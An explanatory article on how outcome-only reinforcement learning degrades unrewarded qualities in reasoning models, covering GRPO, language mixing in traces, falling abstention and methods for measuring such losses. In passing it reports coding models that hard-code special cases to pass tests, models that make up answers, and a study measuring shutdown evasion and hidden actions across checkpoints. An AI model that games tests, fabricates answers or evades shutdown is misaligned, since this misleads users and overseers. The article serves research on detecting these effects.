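# What outcome-only reinforcement learning degrades in reasoning and coding models, and how the losses are found and repaired

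## What the reward pays for and what it leaves free

Outcome-only reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding it for its final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and not for how it got there. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text from a large corpus. Since 2024 it has been the standard way to make reasoning models, which write out their working at length (the reasoning trace) before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports training DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way from a base model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reward checked little besides the answer, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

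An unrewarded quality is anything people want in the output that is not part of the reward. Developers and outside researchers have reported losses in several of these qualities. Some reasoning traces switch between human languages partway through, and some become so terse or strange that people and other models can't easily follow them. Coding models write programs that pass the grading tests without doing the task the tests are meant to check. Other programs do the task but are insecure or hard to maintain. Some reasoning models have become more likely to make up an answer than to say they don't have one.

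### A training step, from prompt to update

For each prompt, the training software samples several complete responses, called rollouts, and a program grades each one. The software then adjusts the model so that rollouts that scored above the group's average become more likely and those that scored below it become less likely.

A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute without a person or a learned judge. Mroueh (2025) distinguishes three kinds in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*: matching the model's answer to a known one, running code against tests, and checking constraints such as the output's format. The reward is usually 1 or 0. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still gives the objective in this form: a rollout earns 1 if its extracted answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average reward.

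The algorithm behind R1-Zero is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. Its central quantity is the advantage: how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the average of its group. In a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, rollout i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The older algorithm PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO makes do with the group's average.

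When rewards are 1 or 0, the advantage depends only on the share p of rollouts that succeed. Mroueh gives it as √((1−p)/p) for a correct rollout and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. If half the group succeeds, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one rollout in sixteen succeeds, it gets about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so training on a hard problem strongly reinforces whatever that one rollout contained. If all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

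*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token of a rollout (a word or piece of a word) the same advantage, regardless of what that token contributed to the result. If a model solves an equation but switches from English to Chinese for two sentences along the way, the tokens in those sentences receive the same advantage as the tokens in the step that led to the solution.

R1-Zero shows how little a reward can contain. Each of its 10,400 training steps took 32 questions and sampled 16 rollouts for each. The reward was the sum of two terms with equal weight:

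reward = accuracy + format

For mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise; for competition programming, solutions were checked with a compiler and a set of test cases. The format reward required only that the model put its reasoning inside designated tags. Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the reward this simple. They skipped supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided learned reward models because they had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Those are good reasons, but the resulting reward did not depend on the reasoning trace's language, clarity or length.

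### The penalty for drifting

GRPO has one term that could protect unrewarded qualities, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically a frozen copy of the model from before training. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In principle, this preserves all of the reference model's behavior, including habits nobody thought to reward.

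The strength of the KL penalty depends on its coefficient, β. Mroueh solves for the model that would maximise the GRPO objective exactly, leaving aside the clipping that GRPO uses to limit single updates. In that solution, a response's new probability is its probability under the reference model times exp(A/β), where A is the response's advantage, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, even an advantage of 0.01 gives a factor of about 22,000 before rescaling, so the penalty restrains the model very little. R1-Zero stayed near its starting point over any short stretch mostly because each update was small.

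Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps, about 25 times over the run. They wanted to leave room for exploration over thousands of steps while keeping the training stable. As a result, the penalty never tied the finished model to the original one. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, omits the penalty entirely, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets its coefficient to zero and cites other recent work that does the same.

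In Mroueh's solution, the factor exp(A/β) is the same for every correct response to a prompt, readable or not, so raising β again would slow the change in readability only by slowing the gain in correct answers too.

### Falling, rising and drifting

With the reward this narrow and the anchor this loose, an unrewarded quality can move in three ways.

A behavior becomes less common in training if it lowers the reward. Abstention, meaning declining to answer, is the clearest example, because "I don't know" scores zero when the reward depends only on matching the correct answer, while a guess is sometimes right.

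Response length can rise without being rewarded directly if longer responses help to earn reward. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, though neither term of the reward depended on length, because longer working led to more correct answers. Not all such growth is useful. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the GRPO version's responses were on average 43.9% longer than those of the version trained only to imitate examples (745 tokens against 518). Some of the extra length was needless checking. Because they did not compare the GRPO version with the untrained model, the difference does not show how much length reinforcement learning added.

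A quality that does not affect the reward may drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the language of a reasoning trace can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected reward. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because the example text is a fixed target. They note that the reward permits the drift but does not by itself cause it. Consistent with this, for two of three small models, reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their random seed had more trouble following one another's traces than supervised runs did, which suggests that each run drifted in a different direction. The experiments used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one set of school-level arithmetic problems, so the finding may not hold for large models.

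### The rule behind all three

A short derivation covers all of these cases. Suppose an update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηA), where A is the response's advantage and η (eta) is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that an idealised algorithm, the natural policy gradient, makes this exact update if the model has a separate parameter for every possible response.

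Let q be the quality of interest. For language mixing, q is 1 if a response mixes languages and 0 if it does not, so the mean of q is the mixing rate. After the update,

new mean of q = mean(q · exp(ηA)) / mean(exp(ηA))

with both means on the right taken over the old model's responses. Subtracting the old mean leaves

change in q = Cov(q, exp(ηA)) / mean(exp(ηA))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Nothing so far is an approximation. For a small step, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA, and advantages average zero by construction, so the denominator is close to 1. That gives the rule:

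change in q ≈ η · Cov(q, A)

An unrewarded quality moves, on average, by the step size times its covariance with the advantage. With rewards of 1 and 0, the covariance on a single prompt is √(p(1−p)) times the quality's rate among correct rollouts minus its rate among wrong ones, where p is the fraction of rollouts that are correct. A trainer can therefore tell which way a quality is being pushed by comparing the two rates. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which applies the exact identity to software that controls AI agents, proves that if the average level of a feature never falls as the advantage rises, the update cannot lower that feature, whatever the step size.

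For example, one prompt might have eight rollouts, four correct and four wrong, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Three of the correct rollouts and one of the wrong ones mix languages. The step size is 0.1.

| Rollouts | Number | Advantage | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mixed languages | 3 | +1 | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Correct, one language | 1 | +1 | 12.5% | 13.7% |
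| Wrong, mixed languages | 1 | −1 | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| Wrong, one language | 3 | −1 | 37.5% | 33.8% |

The covariance is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.025. The mixing rate therefore rises from 50% to about 52.5% (52.49% without the approximation), even though the reward has no term for language.

If the same update repeats until every answer to this prompt is correct, mixing rises to 75% and stops there, because reweighting by correctness cannot change the proportions among the correct responses. It also cannot introduce a quality that no response had at the start. Real runs can have more extreme results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero under an accuracy-only reward.

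The example also shows how drift can start by chance. Suppose mixing has no connection to correctness, and four of the eight rollouts happen to mix. At least three of the four correct rollouts will mix in 17 cases out of 70, or about 24%, and a lean at least that strong in the other direction is just as common. The update is the same whether the lean comes from chance or from a real connection. Over many prompts most of these accidents cancel, but not perfectly, and the remainder can accumulate because the reward has no term to correct it.

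### Evidence for the rule

The exact version is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive it for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and call the effect hitchhiking. They first built a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A hidden variable set the chance of reward, and a separate trait was only correlated with that variable. With the same reward, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

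Their test on a real model is more informative. They gave a 0.5-billion-parameter model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user naming one of the options, and rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the hint was right across training runs, then measured how the model responded to wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, showed almost no such effect. This makes sense, because with four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information. The models learned to follow hints when doing so earned more reward, and they kept following them when the hints were wrong.

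Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 updates. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally rose, features that correlated negatively generally fell, and unrelated ones stayed near their starting level overall. The initial correlations thus generally predicted the direction of change, which the Price equation does not guarantee. The covariance estimates also tracked the measured changes with a correlation of 0.98, but the equation is an identity that holds for any reweighting, so this close fit mainly confirms that they sampled enough responses.

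Outcome-only training also tends to reduce the variety of a model's responses. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) expresses the change in entropy as the negative of the covariance between how likely a token already is and its advantage, which is how strongly the update favours it. Likely tokens tend to have high advantages, so entropy usually falls and the responses grow more alike.

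### What the idealisation leaves out

The idealised rule treats the probability of each response to each prompt as separately adjustable, so an update leaves every prompt outside the batch unchanged. In a neural network, all responses come from the same weights, so an update on an algebra problem also changes how the model writes a letter. This is the most serious gap between the rule and real training, because it means that a quality of the responses can change on prompts that were never in the training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO only on mathematics. Its average success on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, rose from 22.7% to 30.2%, but the share of prompts it got right at least once in 64 attempts fell from 80.5% to 72.9%.

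Responses to the same prompt are not independent of each other. Wrong rollouts often share a long opening with correct ones, and *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) connects this to a known problem in which penalising wrong rollouts also lowers the probability of the good reasoning they share with correct ones. Developers also train with general-purpose optimisers such as AdamW, not the natural policy gradient, and the steps these optimisers take need not be proportional to the advantage.

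The exact Price equation still holds here because it uses the actual change in each response's probability, but that change is known only after the update. Soubki and colleagues say that their method accounts for changes and does not forecast them. The covariance shifts as the model changes, and most of the features they tracked levelled off within three to five steps while accuracy kept improving. Counting how often a quality appears in correct and wrong rollouts is therefore a good way to see the current pressure on it, but it does not reliably predict how common that quality will be a thousand steps later.

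### Damaged, or never acquired

A low score after training does not prove that the training lowered it. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, against 71.7% for DeepSeek's next checkpoint, which had first been trained to imitate a few thousand example responses. R1-Zero went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without being taught to follow instructions in between, so it probably never had the skill. The base model's score on the same test would settle the question.

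R1-Zero's base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this might be why R1-Zero mixes languages. The base model could probably already mix them, so the question is whether reinforcement learning made the mixing more frequent. The answer matters for the repair. A trainer can limit damage from reinforcement learning by changing the training or going back to an earlier checkpoint, but a skill the model never had must be taught, usually with examples or a new reward term.

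A test can understate what a model could do before training. Sullivan and Koller found that their base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B got 20% of problems right when they graded the last answer in its output. The model often answered the question and then went on to new questions of its own. On another 41% of problems, its first answer was right but the grading missed it because of the text that followed. Reinforcement learning brought the score to 79%, but about two-thirds of that gain came from learning to stop after answering. Using 20% as the baseline would therefore greatly overstate how much mathematics the training taught. If a test understates the starting level of a quality that isn't rewarded, a real loss can look like no change.

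## How to show that the training caused a loss

People have noticed losses in unrewarded qualities in several ways. DeepSeek's developers saw R1-Zero mix languages when they read its output. OpenAI's tests at the release of its reasoning model o3 showed that it made up answers more often than its predecessor, o1. Programmers complained about coding assistants that wrote special cases to get past the tests. Outside researchers Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested released models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that DeepSeek-R1 left 81 factual questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with the same base, left 480.

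These observations show that outputs differ, but not why. Comparing two released models gives the weakest evidence about the cause, because much else usually changed between them. Comparing checkpoints, saved copies of one model at different points in training, gives better evidence. The strongest evidence comes from training twice from the same starting model and changing only the reward.

### Comparing released models

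R1 and V3 share a base model but were trained differently after that. R1 went through supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of reinforcement learning, the second of which also used learned reward models. The fall from 480 unanswered questions to 81 therefore can't be attributed to the reward for correct answers.

In a position paper about such comparisons, Tu and colleagues accept that training with verifiable rewards works, but argue that three confounds often inflate its reported gains. Evaluators may allow the trained model more attempts per problem than its baseline. The trained model may answer questions it used to decline, often with more confidence than it should have. The test questions may also have been in the training data. Tu and colleagues audited each confound separately.

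For the second, they gave factual questions to three families of models. The table shows how many questions each model left unanswered, its accuracy on the questions that all models in its family attempted, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it is right.

| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
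| 14B, supervised on R1's outputs | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, supervised on R1's outputs | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The number of questions differed between families, so the counts can be compared only within a family. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, abstention fell about as much under supervised fine-tuning as under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may still be the cause in both cases, because the supervised models were trained on outputs from R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, and they may have learned from those outputs to always answer. On the questions that both R1 and V3 attempted, R1 was more accurate and better calibrated,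 so calibration did not always get worse.

To check the effect of unequal evaluations, Tu and colleagues retested published models with one grader, one family of prompts and the average of 32 single attempts per problem. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, down from a published 46.7%. Its starting model scored 31.2% in the same setup, so the apparent gain disappeared. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) had also found no significant difference between these two models. Other results held up: DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 38.5%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B did slightly better than its published score. Comparing a "before" score from one paper with an "after" score from another can produce an apparent loss in the same way.

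One way to test for contamination is to give a model the first 80% of each problem and have it complete the text and answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of MATH-500, an older test, but none of AIME 2025, which was released after the model. AIME problems are much harder, so leakage need not explain the whole gap. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are closer in difficulty, and Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered three of 30 problems on the first and none on the second. The stronger sign of leakage is that a Llama 3 model correctly answered only 2.8% of the same MATH-500 problems.

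Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for anyone reporting results from this kind of training:

- equal sampling budgets, with accuracy plotted against the number of attempts and at least three random seeds
- abstention, shared accuracy and calibration alongside every accuracy score, plus a test of how much the grades move when the judge's instructions change
- a contamination check, with at least one clean test set

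These are good rules for measuring a change, but following them does not show what caused it. Tu and colleagues ran no reward ablations, which would have required new training runs, and they say that similar losses occur under other kinds of training.

### Following one model through training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed behavior such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted actions. The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% after preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses. It reached 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8%. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown a decrease without revealing that the rate had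 risen in between.

Most of that rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The rise after that, from 38.2% to 46.1%, is six prompts and could easily be noise. The later fall, from 35 prompts to nine, is much larger. But the evaluation cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so changes in response length may have affected the rate too.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the causal importance and sufficiency of reasoning traces before, during and after training. To test causal importance, they cut the trace short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. If the probability barely changes, the answer was fixed before the model wrote the trace. To test sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and asked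 a second model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

After a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, the causal importance of its reasoning traces had fallen on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On puzzles where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well, so keeping a useful trace would have earned little extra reward.

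An average over all prompts can hide differences between problems. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning in correct rollouts. The ratings improved early in training on problems the model could learn, but stayed low on many of those it could not. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that its error measure for overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when Qwen3-8B was trained with a correctness-only reward, though the test had only 30 problems.

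Comparing checkpoints shows when a quality changed and rules out differences in the base model as the cause. It can't separate the effect of the reward from that of other things that happened over the same steps, such as a change in the training problems or the accumulation of thousands of updates.

### Changing only the reward

Yu and colleagues also trained the same model with the sufficiency score added to the reward. Sufficiency and causal importance both rose, and accuracy was about the same as with the outcome-only reward. A model could inflate this score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers graded the traces again after removing restatements of the question, and the improvement remained.

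*SAVOR* (2026) reports an ablation in the other direction, on a model that answers questions about images. Removing the calibration reward left accuracy largely unchanged but raised calibration error from 0.085 to 0.268.

Such experiments show that the extra reward term caused the difference between the two runs, but they don't by themselves show that the outcome reward lowered the quality. Any long run of updates might lower it, and the extra term might merely prevent that. Measuring the starting checkpoint shows whether the quality fell, and a third run with random rewards helps to explain why. If the quality falls just as far in that run, rewarding correct answers is probably not the cause.

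Training with random rewards can change a model a great deal. In work reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. The effect depends on the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes two OLMo-2 checkpoints that had different outcomes after training on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. All the runs in a comparison therefore need to start from exactly the same weights.

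Comparisons between rewards also need several training seeds per reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares two reward schemes in a carefully matched design, with the same training settings, a named judge and three evaluation runs. But repeating the evaluation measures only the noise in testing a finished model. Sullivan and Koller's small models seemed to drift in different directions when only the training seed differed, so researchers who train only once per reward could mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the reward.

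### What to hold fixed

Every checkpoint should get the same questions. The prompt format is harder to choose, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do worse without their usual chat template, while some base models may do better without one. If a loss appears in only one format, the training may have changed how well the model handles particular formats and little else.

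Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy vary by up to 15 percentage points with temperature alone, and they advise tuning it separately for each model. Separate tuning is sensible for measuring how well each model can perform, but it adds a second difference between the checkpoints when the goal is to find out what training changed. The main comparison should therefore use one temperature, with a few others as a check. Temperature zero is a risky default, since DeepSeek's researchers avoided it because it made long responses repetitive and scores unstable between checkpoints.

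Longer responses alone can create an apparent loss. If a model has a 2% chance of switching languages in every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, about 18% of its 10,000-token traces will mix languages, compared with 2% of its 1,000-token traces. Reporting the rate both per response and per 1,000 tokens separates the effect of length from a change in the model's tendency to switch. The length limit should be the same for all checkpoints and high enough that few responses reach it.

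The program that runs a model can change its scores and responses considerably. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights at temperature zero in six programs. One reasoning model's score on school arithmetic ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. On science questions, its responses were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter in one program than in the reference program. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within a single program, changing only the code that computes attention, a core operation of the model, altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

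If an AI judge does the grading, its version and instructions must stay the same, and even then its grades vary. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the same judge graded the same 100 items four times at temperature zero and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The measured difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how much apparent change noise alone can produce.

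Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after training, but for yes-or-no grades they cancel only in part. With a judge that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a true rise from 5% to 8% would appear as a rise from 8.75% to 11%. The false alarms cancel, but the measured rise is a quarter smaller than the true one.

The biases may also differ between checkpoints. Alparslan and colleagues had a second judge grade the same responses, and it agreed with the first on 55% of them at step 200, barely better than chance, and on 88% at the end. The 88% is weak evidence that the judges agree on what to flag, because the first judge flagged only nine of the 76 final responses, and a second judge that flagged nothing would have agreed just as often.

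Test results can also depend on whether the model's reasoning is switched on. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on harmful medical advice, and its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. This was supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may have different effects, but testing both ways takes little effort.

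### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a trainer wants to detect a rise in language mixing from 5% to 8%. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and 80% power means that it catches a real rise of this size four times in five. The number of independent prompts needed per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that gives

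n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

With the imperfect judge described above, the number rises to about 2,750. With only 76 prompts, a rate of 25% would have to rise to about 46% for the test to have the same power.

Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If 6% of prompts start to produce mixing and 3% stop, about 780 are enough. Sampling each prompt repeatedly helps less than it seems to, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Eight responses with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, so the trainer would still need roughly 600 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for both paired comparisons and repeated sampling.

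Testing many qualities raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software that corrects for this. When Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

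### Measurements to take before training

A trainer should record the following for the starting checkpoint, and keep the weights and the raw responses so that a later judge can grade them again:

- the rate of each quality of interest, with some responses read by hand to catch grading errors
- the same rate among correct and wrong rollouts separately, which shows which way the reward will push at first
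- the difference between two samples from the unchanged model, and between two gradings of the same responses
- the distribution of response lengths, and the share of responses that reach the limit
- the number of questions left unanswered, the total asked, and the accuracy on the rest
- the results with reasoning switched on and off, if the model allows both

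## Language mixing in reasoning traces

When a reasoning model gets a mathematics question in Chinese, it may write most of its working in Chinese but use the English word "undefined" where a Chinese term would do. A reader who knows a little English can still follow this. The model may also get stuck, switch to English and continue in English for the rest of the trace, which makes its working hard to check for anyone who reads only Chinese.

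A trace can also be entirely in the wrong language. If the question is in Ukrainian and the trace is all in English, the trace never switches languages, but a Ukrainian user has the same difficulty reading it. A measure of mixing therefore has to detect traces wholly in the wrong language as well as switches within a trace.

### Counting switches and foreign words

Mathematical notation has to be removed before language switches are counted, because solutions written in Chinese normally contain "sin", "ABC" and "x". In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) remove formulas, digits, Greek letters, function names and the labels of points and variables. They then sort the remaining text by script and record a switch wherever it changes between Chinese and English. Code also has to be removed, since most programming keywords are English. *Magistral*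 (2025), the technical report on the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, describes removing both formulas and code blocks.

Sorting by script can separate Chinese from English but not French from English. That takes a language classifier, a program that guesses the language from words or letter patterns. Classifiers often assign one language to a whole text, so a trace with a few foreign words is labeled with its main language. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) instead identifies the language of each word, with 93.3% accuracy on held-out text. Even at that accuracy, a 1,000-word trace in a single language could appear to contain 67 foreign words. Trainers should therefore measure how much mixing the detector reports on text known to be in one language.

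After this cleaning, three measures cover most of what matters: the share of problems with at least one switch, the number of switches, and the share of words outside the prompt's language. Traces with the same share of foreign words can have very different numbers of switches. For example, a 1,000-word Chinese trace with 100 English words is 10% foreign, but it has two switches if the English words form one passage in the middle and 200 if they are scattered singly.

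Linguists have standard indices for the same distinction. Lin and Jurgens use the I-Index, the fraction of neighbouring word pairs in which the language changes, which is 0.002 for the single passage and 0.2 for the scattered words. They also use the M-Index, which measures how evenly a text divides among N languages with shares p₁ to p_N:

M-Index = (1 − Σpᵢ²) / ((N − 1) · Σpᵢ²)

It is 0 for a text in one language and 1 for an even split. Both versions of the example score (1 − 0.82) / 0.82, or about 0.22.

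### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek. After seeing R1-Zero mix English and Chinese, its researchers added a language-consistency reward to the training of R1:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

*DeepSeek-R1* reports an ablation of a reward for language consistency. A 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on R1-style reasoning data, went through reinforcement learning with and without the reward. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and held steady with it. Mathematics scores were comparable in the two runs, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

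The drop is therefore a real loss, and the extra term prevented it. But without a run on random rewards, it isn't clear that rewarding correct answers caused the loss.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) suggests that language switching is linked to gains in correctness. The experiments used GRPO to train three small models on school arithmetic in five languages, giving 15 combinations of model and language. The reward had no term for language. In seven combinations, the share of words in the prompt's language fell below 15% as the models switched to English. In the other eight, it stayed above 80%. Accuracy rose by an average of 33 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. Part of this difference is because the first group had more room to improve. Five of its seven combinations involved OLMo2-1B, an English-centred model that started with very low scores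 in most of the languages.

When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning traces fell from 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. During training, rollouts that switched to English were more often correct, so English became more common, as the covariance rule predicts.

Harder problems can cause the same collapse. After 2,000 steps of training on arithmetic problems in Korean, 94% of the words a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote were still Korean. When the training data also included harder problems, the share was 14.5% after the same number of steps. A trainer who checks for language mixing only on an easy dataset could miss it.

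### Tracing it through released models

Li and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems in Chinese to two families of models at different stages of training to find out when language mixing appears.

| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens outside Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
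| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The instruct and chat models, which learned from mostly single-language examples and human preferences, mixed languages least, and the reasoning models generally mixed them more. English prompts led to almost no mixing, with a highest rate of 0.6% among the reasoning models.

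Length explains only part of the difference. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about 4.6 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.5 for the base model and 0.5 for the instruct model. The later QwQ-32B switched only 1.7 times per 1,000 tokens, about as often as the base model. Li and colleagues suspect that its developers added some constraint on language. They also call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary, because these models went through other training stages.

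In the table, R1-Zero surprisingly mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, even though R1 was trained with a language reward that DeepSeek added because of R1-Zero's mixing. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding is responsible. They always took the model's most likely next token, so a language switch with a 10% chance at some point in the trace would never appear. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1 during training, which allows such switches. Repeating the test at a normal sampling temperature would show whether greedy decoding explains the result.

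Which model mixes languages more depends on the measure. R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens outside Chinese than R1 did, 0.82% against 0.38%. But dividing the switches by the share of affected problems gives about two switches per affected trace for R1-Zero and 16 for R1. So R1-Zero rarely changed language but then stayed in the other one for a while, whereas R1 inserted many short pieces of English. A reward that counts foreign words rather than switches would be expected to produce this pattern, but two models are too few to establish that the reward caused it.

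R1-Zero also does not show a rise in language mixing over its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which mixed languages on 32.2% of problems. Li and colleagues discount that figure because the base model often rambled about irrelevant things, so the best-known case of language mixing has no usable measurement from before reinforcement learning.

They also tested successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training, this time on English problems.

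| Training step | Responses that mix | Average score when mixed | Average score in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than the others, so GRPO reinforced them and mixing spread. By step 1,200 they no longer scored higher, but mixing kept rising. The change in scores may be noise, because the exact percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint and only nine in a single language at step 1,200. The rise in mixing from 25% to 100% is far too large to be noise, but it comes from one small model, and the larger distilled models that Li and colleagues tested never mixed on English prompts.

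### Defect or useful strategy

DeepSeek treated language mixing as a defect and accepted a small loss of performance to remove it. Li and colleagues argue that mixing is a useful strategy and that trainers should be careful about suppressing it.

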